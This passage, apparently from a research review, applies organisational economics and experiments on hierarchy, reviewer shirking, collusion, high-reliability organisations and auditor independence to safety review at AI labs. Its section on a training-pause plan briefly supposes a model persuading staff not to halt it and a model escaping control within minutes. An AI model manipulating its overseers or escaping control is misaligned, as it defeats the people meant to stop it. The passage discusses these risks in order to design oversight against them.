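The formulas *p*² and *p*(2 − *p*) hold only if reviewers judge independently, as Sah and Stiglitz assumed. They also left out incentives, because other economists had already written a great deal about them. Their reviewers can only say yes or no, but a lab can also limit a release, as OpenAI did with Astra. In their main model, one project's value doesn't depend on the others, whereas one lab's release may push a competitor to hurry.

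The basic formulas also assume that the proposals stay the same however they are reviewed. A development team that expects two vetoes might build a safer model, hide the model's problems better or stop proposing risky ideas. Sah and Stiglitz noted that because a hierarchy accepts fewer projects, it would have to pay inventors more for each accepted project to get the same effort.

They did relax one assumption by letting reviewers choose how strict to be. Suppose a good project gains 1, a bad one loses 1, and a reviewer's estimate of a project's value may be off by up to 2 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A lenient reviewer who accepts any estimate above −1 passes every good project and half the bad ones. A strict reviewer who accepts only estimates above 1 blocks every bad project and half the good ones.

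When more than a third of the projects are good, both reviewers in a hierarchy should be lenient. Together they pass every good project and only a quarter of the bad ones. When fewer than a third are good, one reviewer should be strict, and the other then adds nothing. More generally, Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers in a polyarchy should be stricter, because nobody will recheck what they approve and many of the projects they see have already been rejected elsewhere. Once reviewers have adjusted, requiring both to approve a project may therefore stop no more bad projects than letting either one approve it.

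A lenient reviewer may therefore be doing her job properly, as long as her colleague checks carefully. The arrangement fails if both are lenient because each thinks the other is being careful.

### Why extra checkers may take less care

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work. An extra guard might also be an insider who helps thieves, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Similar problems could arise at an AI lab. Reviewers could rely on each other, shared faulty tests could mislead them all, and developers could take more risks because they expect review to catch their mistakes.

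A little shirking is enough to cancel the benefit of a second veto. If Petra and Omar each let through 45% of unsafe releases instead of 20%, together they will pass about two of every ten unsafe releases, the same as one careful reviewer.

Ting pointed out in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) that earlier models of redundancy missed this problem because they treated each agency's behaviour as fixed. Game theorists call a simple version of the problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a reviewer who looks closely at a model always finds the flaw but loses 1 in time and trouble. If nobody looks, every reviewer loses 10. A lone reviewer always looks, since losing 10 is worse than losing 1.

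With *n* reviewers, each is tempted to leave the job to the others. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each skips the close look with probability *x*. At that probability, looking and skipping are equally attractive, so 10*x*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1. With two reviewers, each skips 10% of the time, and both skip 1% of the time. The chance that nobody looks rises to about 3% with three reviewers and nearly 8% with ten.

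Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a similar model of lawmaking, in which several bodies can each veto a bill. Each reads bills closely only some of the time, so occasionally a bill passes that none of them read closely.

A lab can reduce shirking by giving each reviewer a separate job. Petra might be responsible for biological dangers and Omar for cyberattacks, so that neither could assume the other had looked. But then nobody would give a second opinion on either danger. The lab could instead ask both reviewers to assess both dangers and submit written judgements before seeing each other's. This would prevent copying, though both might still review hastily.

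### Why a reviewer may side with the team

A careful reviewer may still keep quiet about what she finds. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) modelled an owner who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the agent would rather hide. She can't forge evidence, but she can claim to have found nothing. If her silence is worth more to the agent than reporting is worth to her, they can make a deal that harms the owner. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation.

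The owner can prevent the deal by rewarding the supervisor for reporting, but the reward has to be at least as large as what the agent would pay for silence. If a delayed launch would cost a development team $500,000 in bonuses, the team could offer a reviewer anything up to that and still come out ahead. Instead of cash, the team could give her computing time, put her name on a paper or promise her a better job next year, and she might not think of it as a bribe.

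Large rewards for reporting problems are risky in AI, because evidence of danger is often a matter of interpretation. A supervisor in Tirole's model can't invent a problem, but a safety reviewer whose bonus depends on finding one can usually find something worrying in the logs. Rewarding objections would then replace collusion with unwarranted stops. A fixed salary that the development team can't influence avoids this, but gives her no financial reason to turn down the team's favours.

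*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added an earlier kind of deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. This is harder to catch because there is no suppressed finding to discover. An auditor who compared a reviewer's notes with her reports would find that they matched, so the auditor would also need to check which tests she could have run but didn't.

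### How the power to overrule weakens the search for problems

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can also discourage a subordinate from finding things out. The subordinate's research matters only when the boss hasn't learned the facts herself, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. He stops working when the burden of a little more effort exceeds (1 − *E*)*b*, where *b* is what he gains from getting his way.

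For example, suppose *b* is 1 and the cost of further effort rises steadily, so that the subordinate's chance of learning the facts is 1 − *E*. If the executive understands 20% of releases, the reviewer understands 80%. If the executive's share rises to 50%, the reviewer's falls to 50%, and the chance that at least one of them understands a release falls from 84% to 75%, even though the executive is working harder.

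Now suppose the executive still understands half the releases but lets the reviewer decide whenever the reviewer has learned the facts. If the reviewer gains half as much from the executive's preferred decision as from his own, his chance of understanding a release rises from 50% to 75%. If he is equally happy with either decision, having authority doesn't change that chance, because he can already rely on the executive to do what he wants. Stop authority should therefore increase a reviewer's effort most in labs where executives and reviewers disagree about risk.

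The model applies only loosely to safety review, because its subordinates propose projects and don't object to them. A reviewer who cares about the public might also work just as hard when she expects an executive to overrule her, if only to make it embarrassing to ignore her.

A chief executive may not really be able to give stop authority away. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. Authority below that level is the boss's promise not to overrule, which the boss keeps only as long as breaking it would lose more than it gained.

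Suppose overruling Petra would make her stop searching hard for problems, and this would cost the lab $10 million a year for ten years. A chief executive who cared only about money would respect her veto on a launch worth $50 million but not on one worth $150 million, so an informal veto would fail on the biggest launches. A board or a law can make the promise to respect her veto firmer by taking the decision away from the chief executive, but a board can also break that promise.

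### Central control, local control

In the models so far, a release is a single decision with plenty of time to make it. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied what happens once a dangerous system is running. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants. Complex here means that parts interact in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled means that trouble spreads before anyone has time to think.

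Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. Only people close to a complex system can work out what is going wrong, so they need freedom to act on their own judgement. But tight coupling leaves them no time to debate or improvise, so they need to follow orders and procedures prepared at the centre. A system with both features needs central and local control at once, which Perrow believed no organisation could provide.

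Researchers who studied organisations with dangerous work and good safety records disagreed. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). A carrier has a strict chain of command, but when the deck gets busy, authority moves to whoever knows the job. Even the most junior sailor on deck may stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), by La Porte and Paula Consolini, also discusses such organisations.

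The carriers show that Perrow was wrong to think the combination impossible, but they don't show that an AI lab could copy it. Their crews practise the same landings thousands of times and find out within seconds whether they made a mistake. A lab trains a new model every few months and may not discover a dangerous ability until much later. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to know how many others tried the same methods and failed.

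Heimann (2005), in *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies*, also doubted that organisations could run risky technologies with little or no failure. He pointed to industries with recurring failures and described "cycles of failure". The two-reviewer model suggests how such a cycle might work. After an accident, managers add vetoes. Accidents become rare, but everyone notices the delays, so managers remove the vetoes until the next accident. On this account, the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 would belong to the same pattern as the loss of Challenger.

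### A short pause that anyone may start

Aircraft carrier crews can let junior sailors stop work because delaying a landing by a few minutes usually does little harm. Pausing AI training usually does little harm either, because engineers save copies of a model as it trains and can restart a run from the last copy.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses this in a plan for a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people:

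1. The worried employee tells one designated person, who carries out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while they hold it, in case the model has become good enough at persuasion to talk them out of stopping it.
2. Within an hour, the employee might have to send a justification to the teams that handle compliance and monitor risk.
3. If the threat looks credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
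4. If nobody has settled the matter by then, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause.

Before training resumes, the technical teams must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue.

The plan makes false stops cheap, but it doesn't make them rare. Suppose 200 employees can stop a run on 100,000 chips, and idle chips cost $2 an hour each. If each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping a harmless run each week, the project will have about ten false stops a year. If each stop lasted an hour, they would cost about $2 million in total. If each lasted a week, they would cost about $340 million, and the project would lose about ten weeks of training.

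In the example of 100 releases, a second veto is worthwhile if a false approval does more harm than about five false stops. When a false stop means one idle hour instead of a month's delay, almost any serious danger meets that condition. The comparison is rough, because a pause in training protects against a different danger from a veto on release. Even a mistaken alarm would also cause a long delay if staff had to spend weeks preparing a safety case, unless they could resume quickly once they had shown the alarm was mistaken.

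An employee working for a foreign government could also sabotage the project by repeatedly stopping runs and claiming to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would limit this. Another option is to let employees only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would review quickly. That would prevent most sabotage, but it might be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes, which she thinks nobody can yet rule out.

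Her precedents include the stop cord in Toyota's factories and "stop work authority" in construction, which lets workers refuse dangerous work without punishment. A factory worker can usually point to the faulty part, while an engineer worried about a model may have only a strange pattern in its behaviour and one hour to explain it. If the senior staff who judge the explanation are also responsible for finishing the run on time, they have a reason to restart it when the hour is up.

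## Controlled experiments on hierarchy, exchange between specialists, and independent auditors

Formal models predict what managers and reviewers will do based on assumptions about their behaviour. Experiments can check how people actually behave. Researchers randomly assign people, teams or factories to different arrangements, so the groups differ only by arrangement and chance. The experiments below studied students, hospital scientists and Indian factories, and each tested only part of what an AI lab would want to know.

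### Rank within a small group

*The Path to Glory is Paved with Hierarchy* (Ronay, Greenaway and colleagues, 2012) tested whether small groups get more done when some members feel more powerful than others. The researchers randomly assigned 138 undergraduates to write about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or their last trip to the supermarket. They then put the students into 46 groups of three. In some groups all three members had written about having power, in others all three had written about lacking it, and the mixed groups had one student from each writing task.

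Each group did two tasks. One required all three members to fit their work together. They searched their own grids of letters for words, and the group had five minutes to build sentences containing at least one word from each member. In the other, which one member could have done alone, the group had two minutes per object to list new uses for a newspaper, a paperclip and a brick.

| Average output per group | All high-power | Mixed | All low-power |
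|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 2.53 | 4.50 | 3.07 |
| New uses | 16.58 | 19.33 | 18.07 |

The mixed groups wrote about 1.7 more sentences than the average of the other two kinds. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about a third of a sentence to three sentences. The mixed groups clearly beat the high-power groups, but their lead over the low-power groups was less certain (p = 0.07). On the second task, the differences could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.37).

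Ronay and colleagues concluded that hierarchy helps when people have to coordinate, because it settles who leads and who follows. The evidence that the benefit depends on coordination is weaker than it looks, because the mixed groups also performed best on the second task, and the paper does not report testing whether their advantage was larger on the first. With only 46 groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit on the second task.

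The experiment also had no groups of three people who had all written about the supermarket, so it can't show whether a mixed group beats the most ordinary kind of flat team, three equals who aren't thinking about power. Nobody in the mixed groups had real authority to give orders, set pay or overrule anyone, not even a student who had just remembered being in charge.

A second experiment, with 109 psychology students, used finger lengths as a rough marker of exposure to testosterone before birth, which some researchers link to a desire for dominance. Mixed groups produced 8.07 sentences per member, compared with 5.01 in the high-testosterone groups and 5.61 in the low-testosterone groups. The high-testosterone groups also reported more conflict, which seemed to explain part of their lower output, though the 95% interval for the estimate of this effect only just excluded zero.

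In the second experiment, though, Ronay and colleagues sorted students by a trait they already had, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Men had more "high-testosterone" finger ratios on average, and the researchers did not adjust the ratios for sex, so the groups could have differed in their share of men as well as in their supposed desire for dominance.

A large training run resembles the sentence task because the data, code and hardware all have to work together. Coming up with research ideas is more like listing uses for a brick. If the results carried over, a lab might want a clear leader for each training run and looser arrangements for early research. But both experiments studied rank within a group of a few people, not the number of management layers above it, and a lab with few management layers can still give every project a leader.

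Neither experiment measured safety. Groups did better if they wrote more sentences, and nobody had a reason to stop the work. Higher output can accompany lower safety. Columbia Business School describes a correlational study of about 5,000 Himalayan expeditions in which strong hierarchy was associated with more climbers reaching the summit and more deaths.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

A more realistic experiment tested direct exchange between specialists. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) worked with Harvard Medical School on a grant competition for new uses of medical imaging. Progress in that field requires experts on the machines and experts on the diseases, who are often different people.

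Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to breakout rooms of about 30 to 40 people, four rooms each night. Every participant had a poster that described a medical problem. For 45 minutes half the people in a room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms mainly missed the chance to talk to each other.

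The experiment measured whether two people who had attended on the same night applied for a grant together. Among roughly 26,600 possible pairs, 52 did. The probability was 0.16% for pairs in different rooms and 0.28% for pairs in the same room, an increase of about 75%. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, whereas Boudreau and colleagues would have expected about 11 if the rooms had made no difference.

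The effect is uncertain because it rests on eight extra pairs. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but that is hard to reconcile with their main estimate, which was significant only at the 10% level. Its standard error implies an interval from slightly below zero to about 160%. Meeting probably helped, but the experiment provides little evidence of how much.

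The effect came mostly from people who worked on similar diseases. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs shared a clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. Perhaps they already understood each other's work and so could quickly turn a conversation into a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that sharing a room particularly helped pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician, the combination the grant competition most needed.

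More collaboration did not visibly improve the proposals either, as reviewers gave similar marks to pairs from the same room and pairs from different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues also pointed out that such events take up people's time, and they took no position on whether the events make science more productive.

### The same scientists, six years later

In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) tracked what participants from the same event published from 2013 to 2018. Their study is a follow-up to the same experiment, so it can't count as a replication. Participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people faced each other at close range. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs.

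On average, sharing a room made no measurable difference to how many papers two people wrote together. The estimate was 0.007 fewer papers per pair, with a 95% interval from about 0.035 fewer to 0.021 more. The average pair wrote 0.03 papers together in six years, so most pairs wrote none.

Lane and colleagues then looked at whether the effect depended on how much two people already had in common. They also estimated the effect of a conversation, separately from the effect of sharing a room. People who choose to talk to each other may have been more likely to collaborate anyway, so the researchers based this estimate on the random room assignments. Sharing a room raised the chance of a recorded conversation by about 13 percentage points. If sharing a room affected later work only through those conversations, the effect of one conversation is the effect of sharing a room divided by 0.13, or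 nearly eight times as large.

By this method, a conversation led to 1.17 more joint papers for pairs whose fields partly overlapped (95% interval from 0.21 fewer to 2.56 more). For pairs in the same field, it led to 0.98 fewer (interval from 1.73 to 0.24 fewer). Pairs whose fields did not overlap showed little change.

Lane and colleagues think people need enough shared knowledge to understand each other, but must also know different things to learn from each other. Two neurologists can talk easily, but they may tell each other little that is new and may be competing for the same grants and credit. This could explain why pairs in the same field gained most in the weeks before the grant deadline but wrote fewer papers together later: similar people can start a project quickly, but over several years it matters more that partners know different things.

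That explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are uncertain. Two people's fields could partly overlap only if at least one had described a problem spanning two clinical areas, such as neurology and endocrinology. Only about 300 pairs (1.9%) qualified, and about 80 of those would have shared a room. The interval for their gain includes zero. The calculation also assumes that reading a poster or overhearing someone had no effect without a recorded conversation.

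In a similar estimate for citations, conversation appeared to reduce the number of times two people in the same field cited each other by about three, from 0.87 to −2.2. Because the method produced an impossible negative count, it is safer to trust the direction of this result than its size.

The researchers also measured learning, using the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. A scientist who starts publishing under a colleague's keywords may have picked up a topic from that colleague. Among pairs who had shared three to eleven keywords before the event, a conversation raised this kind of transfer from 4.1% to 7.7% of their later keywords, or about six new keywords per scientist. Pairs who had shared fewer or more keywords showed no clear change.

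Some overlap therefore looks better than none or a great deal, but which kind of overlap matters depends on the outcome. Partly overlapping fields were associated with more joint papers, and a moderate number of shared keywords with more learning, but neither had a clear effect on the other outcome. Some of these results could be due to chance, since two measures of overlap were tested on several outcomes.

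### Engineers and researchers who already share an employer

Boudreau and colleagues studied how scientists find partners. They noted that in a company, managers play a large part in forming teams. A lab that wants a researcher and an engineer to work together can put them on the same project, so a 90-minute event would matter less. Their finding is more relevant to a large lab where people choose their own projects and don't know who is working on what.

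The participants all belonged to Harvard or its affiliated hospitals, but the hospitals have separate owners and managers. In about a fifth of the pairs, both people worked at the same hospital, which makes these pairs the closest match to colleagues at a lab. Sharing a room seemed to help them somewhat more than it helped the other pairs, but the additional effect was smaller than its standard error. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such meetings help people who already share an employer.

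Academic scientists also face different rewards from lab staff. They need credit for their own discoveries, and Lane and colleagues warned that competition within the life sciences might make their results specific to that setting. Engineers and researchers at a lab can both gain from a successful model, although they may still compete for promotion or computing power. So the fall in joint papers between close rivals might be smaller at a lab, or absent.

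These studies may apply more to safety reviewers than to engineers on the same project. A reviewer in another department may not know which engineer could explain an odd result. Regular meetings between reviewers and developers would help reviewers find the right person, and the Harvard results suggest that even a short meeting can change whom people work with. They also suggest that reviewers should know enough about training to follow the conversation.

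The Harvard event did not test whether meeting people makes a reviewer less willing to object to their work, because participants looked for partners and did not judge each other's proposals. Lane and colleagues found fewer citations between people in the same field who had talked, which hardly suggests that they became too friendly. But a reviewer who objects to a colleague's launch may risk much more than a scientist who fails to cite a rival.

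### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on independence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) describes the system that the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had used since 1996. Outside auditors measured each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and submitted a yearly report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors had a conflict of interest when they found illegal pollution.

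*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested what would happen if plants lost that control. According to J-PAL, a research network for randomised trials, the experiment included 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

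The new system changed several things at once:

- **Selection.** Each plant had to use an auditor chosen for it at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit, so an auditor did not have to skip measurements to make money.
- **Back-checks.** An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of the audited plants and repeated the measurements. About 20% of audits got this second look.
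- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. University of Chicago Urban Labs, in a summary with the same title as the paper, says such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, under the new system. These figures imply that about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit under the old system, compared with about 6% under the new one. Auditors also reported pollution levels 50–70% higher under the new system.

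Plants under the new system reduced their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If the plants' pollution followed a bell curve, a reduction of that size would make a plant in the middle cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The researchers had to measure pollution in a separate survey at the end of the experiment, because anyone who relied on the auditors' reports would have thought that the new system made pollution worse.

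An AI lab that made its reviewers more independent might similarly see the number of reported problems rise at first, even if its models were no more dangerous than before. An executive who judged the reform by that number might decide that it had failed, or that the new reviewers were being difficult.

Someone also had to act on the honest reports. The Board used the audits to enforce pollution laws, and it had historically been most likely to penalise the plants that polluted most, which would explain why those plants cleaned up. The experiment did not give auditors the power to close a plant, so it shows that reviewers without the power to stop an activity can still change behaviour when an outside authority reads their reports and can punish what they reveal. A reviewer who reports only to an executive who wants to launch is in a weaker position.

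### Four changes, one result

The same plants received all the changes, so the experiment can't show which ones worked. The back-checks may account for most of the effect. If a random fifth of audits are back-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance that none of them will be checked. That risk might deter cheating even if plants still paid the auditors.

Payment from a pool might instead account for most of the effect, since it removed the auditor's financial reason to please the plant. But a fixed fee alone gives an auditor no reason to measure carefully, because the auditor could make up the numbers and still be paid. Random assignment prevents a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the plant could still offer its assigned auditor a bribe. Each change may well have depended on the others to be effective.

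The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so comparing the two years gives some evidence of its effect. But by the second year auditors also had more experience of the back-checks, and plants had more experience of honest audits, so any improvement could have come from the bonus or from this added experience.

Researchers could have separated the effects of the four changes by tossing a coin for each change at each plant. The changes can be combined in 16 ways, so each combination would have had about 30 of the 473 plants. That would have been enough to estimate each change's average effect roughly, but probably not to show which combinations worked best. Testing the changes as a bundle, as Duflo and colleagues did, was a better way to find out whether reform could work at all.

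A lab might copy only the cheapest part of the Gujarat reform and wrongly expect the full result. For example, it might pay its reviewers from a separate budget but let the development team choose who reviews its model, and have nobody repeat any of the tests. The Gujarat experiment tested the changes together, so it provides no evidence that this would help.

One part of the reform would be easy to copy. Another team could rerun a random fifth of a lab's safety tests and compare the scores, just as the technical agency repeated the pollution measurements. This would catch careless and dishonest testing. It would help less with interpreting the scores, because Gujarat had legal limits for pollution, whereas reviewers of an AI model may agree on a test score and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

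### Bias in people who are trying to be accurate

An auditor who writes down a number just under the limit probably knows that it is wrong, but reviewers can also be wrong without knowing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They developed it after a series of financial scandals in which American accounting firms failed to act independently of the companies they audited.

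Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people said in public with what they judged in private. Affiliation with an interested party influenced participants' judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective, and their private answers mostly matched their public ones. Someone who was knowingly taking a client's side for money would be expected to answer differently in private when rewarded for being right. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman therefore concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

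This suggests that a popular remedy, paying reviewers a bonus for correct predictions about a model, may do little. A reviewer who sincerely thinks the model is safe will believe she is already earning the bonus, so it gives her little reason to reconsider. Asking her to declare her conflicts of interest would also not help if she doesn't notice their effect on her.

The Gujarat results are consistent with this, even though that reform included pay for accuracy. The reform also broke the commercial tie between auditor and plant, and the back-checks compared numbers without determining whether errors were deliberate. The two studies suggest that a lab should first weaken the reviewer's ties to the development team, and treat accuracy pay as an addition.

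An inside reviewer can't cut those ties completely. Petra, the invented reviewer, could have a fixed salary and her own budget and still eat lunch with the people whose model she reviews, own shares in the lab and want it to beat its competitors. A second reviewer from outside, working from the same evidence, might reveal any resulting bias.

### A veto over a costly release

None of these experiments tested a reviewer who worked inside a company and could veto a lucrative release. The Gujarat auditors came closest, but they worked outside the plants and could only report. The Board decided what to do, and it lost no sales when a plant had to clean up.

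A lab could run its own experiment on part of this question. It could plant known flaws in some models, leave others sound, and send them all to reviewers. The reviewers could block the release of a randomly chosen half of the models but only advise on the rest. The lab would then count the flawed models released and the sound models held back in each half.

In the earlier example with two reviewers, 4% of unsafe releases get through when both reviewers can veto, and 12% get through when one can veto and the other only advises. A lab comparing these rules would need about 180 flawed models under each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. No lab has that many major releases, so it would have to run the comparison on small updates or exercises.

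Exercises would show whether reviewers search harder when they can stop a release, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts they should when they and the executive disagree. They would be less informative about the executive, because respecting a veto is easy when the launch is imaginary. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, a chief executive has most reason to break a promise to respect a veto when the launch is most valuable.

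## Statistical studies of research teams, software teams and bank risk control

Records of what real teams and companies did cover far more people and much higher stakes than the experiments. They also let researchers study questions that would be impractical to test by experiment, such as which scientific papers last over twenty years or how banks with weak risk officers fare. But managers and team members chose how these teams and companies were structured, often for reasons that also affected the results, whereas an experiment can assign structures at random.

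### Shared leadership in science

Some journals ask authors to state what each of them did. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected 89,575 of these statements from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE* to see which tasks the same people tended to do. People who conceived or designed a study also tended to supervise it, interpret the results and write the paper. The researchers counted anyone who did at least one of these tasks as a leader. Everyone else had a supporting role, such as collecting data or commenting on a draft.

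A team's L ratio is the number of leaders divided by the number of authors. If two people lead a ten-author paper, the ratio is 0.2 and the team is tall. If all ten lead, it is 1 and the team is flat. The average ratio was about 0.4.

Most papers have no statement of this kind, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to infer who had led the work from clues such as who introduced the references, who was first author and how much each person had published. About 79% of the authors it labelled as leaders had reported leading, and it correctly labelled about 79% of all the authors who had reported leading. The researchers then estimated the L ratio of 16.4 million papers published from 1950 to 2015.

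Flatter teams were more likely to write papers combining topics rarely found together, and less likely to write papers developing existing ideas. Tall teams' papers received more citations in the first ten years, but flat teams' papers had received more after twenty. Leaders published more in tall teams, while supporting authors published more in flat ones. A research director who judged teams after two or three years might therefore prefer tall teams and miss the strengths of flat ones.

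Scientists who do original work may simply prefer flat teams. To account for this, Xu and colleagues used fixed effects, a method that here compares each author's papers with the same author's other papers. They also adjusted for team size, grants and career age, and the pattern remained.

However, comparing the same person's work across projects doesn't remove differences between the projects. A speculative idea may attract three equal partners, while a survey of a well-known disease may need two people to plan it and thirty to collect samples. Giving those thirty a share of the planning wouldn't make the survey's topic new. Xu and colleagues accept that the causes remain unclear, though they suggest giving junior scientists leading roles to increase innovation.

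Another weakness is that the inferred ratios had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported ones, so they capture a little under half of the variation. The oldest contribution statements date from 2003, so the finding about influence after twenty years depends entirely on inferred ratios. The finding about novelty could also be partly an artefact of the method. If every author contributes references from a different field, the network may infer several leaders, and the paper is also likely to combine unusual topics.

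The result may also depend on who counts as a leader. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of scientific teams in East Asia, uses the same broad definition but mentions a stricter one that includes only people who "conceived and designed the experiments". If two of a paper's ten authors designed the experiments and three others wrote the text, its L ratio is 0.5 under the broad definition and 0.2 under the stricter one.

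### Creative and commercial success in start-ups

The L ratio describes how a few authors share the leadership of one paper. It doesn't count layers of management, and a flat team may work within a university that has many. Lee (2022), in *The myth of the flat start‐up*, studied these layers directly in games start-ups. Flatter companies made more novel products but were more likely to fail commercially.

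Lee's explanation is that a flat structure helps people come up with ideas but makes it harder to carry them out, because the few managers have too many people to direct. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Why startups need hierarchical structure*, Lee added that employees without managers may start competing for projects, and that men, usually the majority, tend to gain influence and take the most promising work. The resulting conflicts can drive people out of the company.

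Kidwai (2022), in *Agile team structures may stunt innovation and creativity, study finds*, describes research with a less favourable result for flat teams. Informal management replaced official management, and the resulting peer pressure could reduce innovation. Removing managers from the organisation chart therefore doesn't necessarily give everyone more freedom. An employee can identify her manager and appeal to someone above him, but it is harder to appeal against an influential colleague with no official power.

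The pattern in start-ups could also have other causes. Founders who care more about making an original game than about selling it may dislike managers, in which case their goals would explain both the structure and the poor sales. Profit might also come before the managers, because a company whose game sells well can afford to hire them.

### The average across 54 studies

*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 earlier studies covering 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse on average (the correlation between hierarchy and performance was −0.08). They also scored slightly lower on viability (−0.11), which is roughly a team's ability to keep working together.

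These effects are small enough that a team's level of hierarchy would barely help predict its performance. If hierarchy and performance both followed bell curves, about 47% of teams with above-average hierarchy would perform above average, compared with about 53% of other teams.

Hierarchy seemed to harm teams by increasing conflict. The harm was greater in teams whose members had different skills and in teams where people could gain or lose rank. Greer and colleagues also originally reported greater harm in teams whose membership kept changing, but that result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected a coding error.

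They found no support for the idea that hierarchy helps by improving coordination, or that it helps more when members depend heavily on each other's work. This counts against Ronay and colleagues' explanation for their sentence-building experiment. Hierarchy had a more positive effect when the task was ambiguous.

AI research projects are often ambiguous, and they bring together engineers and researchers with different skills. These results suggest that ambiguity is a reason to have a clear leader, but that a mix of skills is a reason not to. An average over thousands of other teams can't show which matters more in an AI project. In studies that only observed teams, hierarchy may also be a result of conflict rather than its cause, for example if a manager put someone firmly in charge because the team was quarrelling.

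*A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* reached a compatible result from 50 estimates covering 3,198 teams. Teams that shared leadership performed better. The relationship was stronger in studies that measured shared leadership by mapping who led whom than in studies that asked members how much leadership they shared overall.

### Why these results can all be true

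The studies measured different kinds of hierarchy and different kinds of success.

| Study | What varied | Better with less hierarchy | Worse with less hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Share of a paper's authors who led it | Novelty, influence after 20 years, supporting authors' output | Citations within 10 years, leaders' output |
| Lee | Layers of management in a start-up | Creative success | Commercial success |
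| Greer and colleagues | Hierarchy within a team | Performance and viability, slightly | No clear result on average |

Suppose a flat games studio starts ten original games and finishes two, while a studio with more managers starts five and finishes three. A study of ideas would correctly rank the flat studio higher because it had twice as many, and a study of sales would correctly rank it lower because it has fewer games to sell.

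The small negative average in Greer and colleagues' analysis doesn't contradict Lee either. A start-up can have several managers and still let the people under each of them work as equals. Similarly, a lab could have several people share the leadership of each early research project and still employ enough managers to notice when two projects are duplicating work.

None of these studies measured safety. A paper's novelty or a game's profitability does not show whether anyone raised a concern during the work or what happened to that concern.

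### Predicting faults in Windows Vista

Software offers a more direct measure of technical quality, because users report failures. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested whether Microsoft's organisation chart could predict which parts of the Windows Vista operating system would fail. Vista had more than 50 million lines of code, and several thousand engineers had worked on it. The researchers counted the failures of 3,404 individual binaries, the program files that a computer runs, in the first six months after release.

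They used eight measures to describe the organisation behind each binary. They explained the measures with a hypothetical company of 100 people in three departments, whose engineers had edited one binary 250 times.

| Measure for one binary | Invented company | Expected to mean lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited it and still work there | 32 | More |
| Engineers who edited it and have left | 0 | More |
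| Edits | 250 | More |
| Level of the lowest manager whose staff made at least three-quarters of the edits | Two levels below the department heads | Nearer the top |
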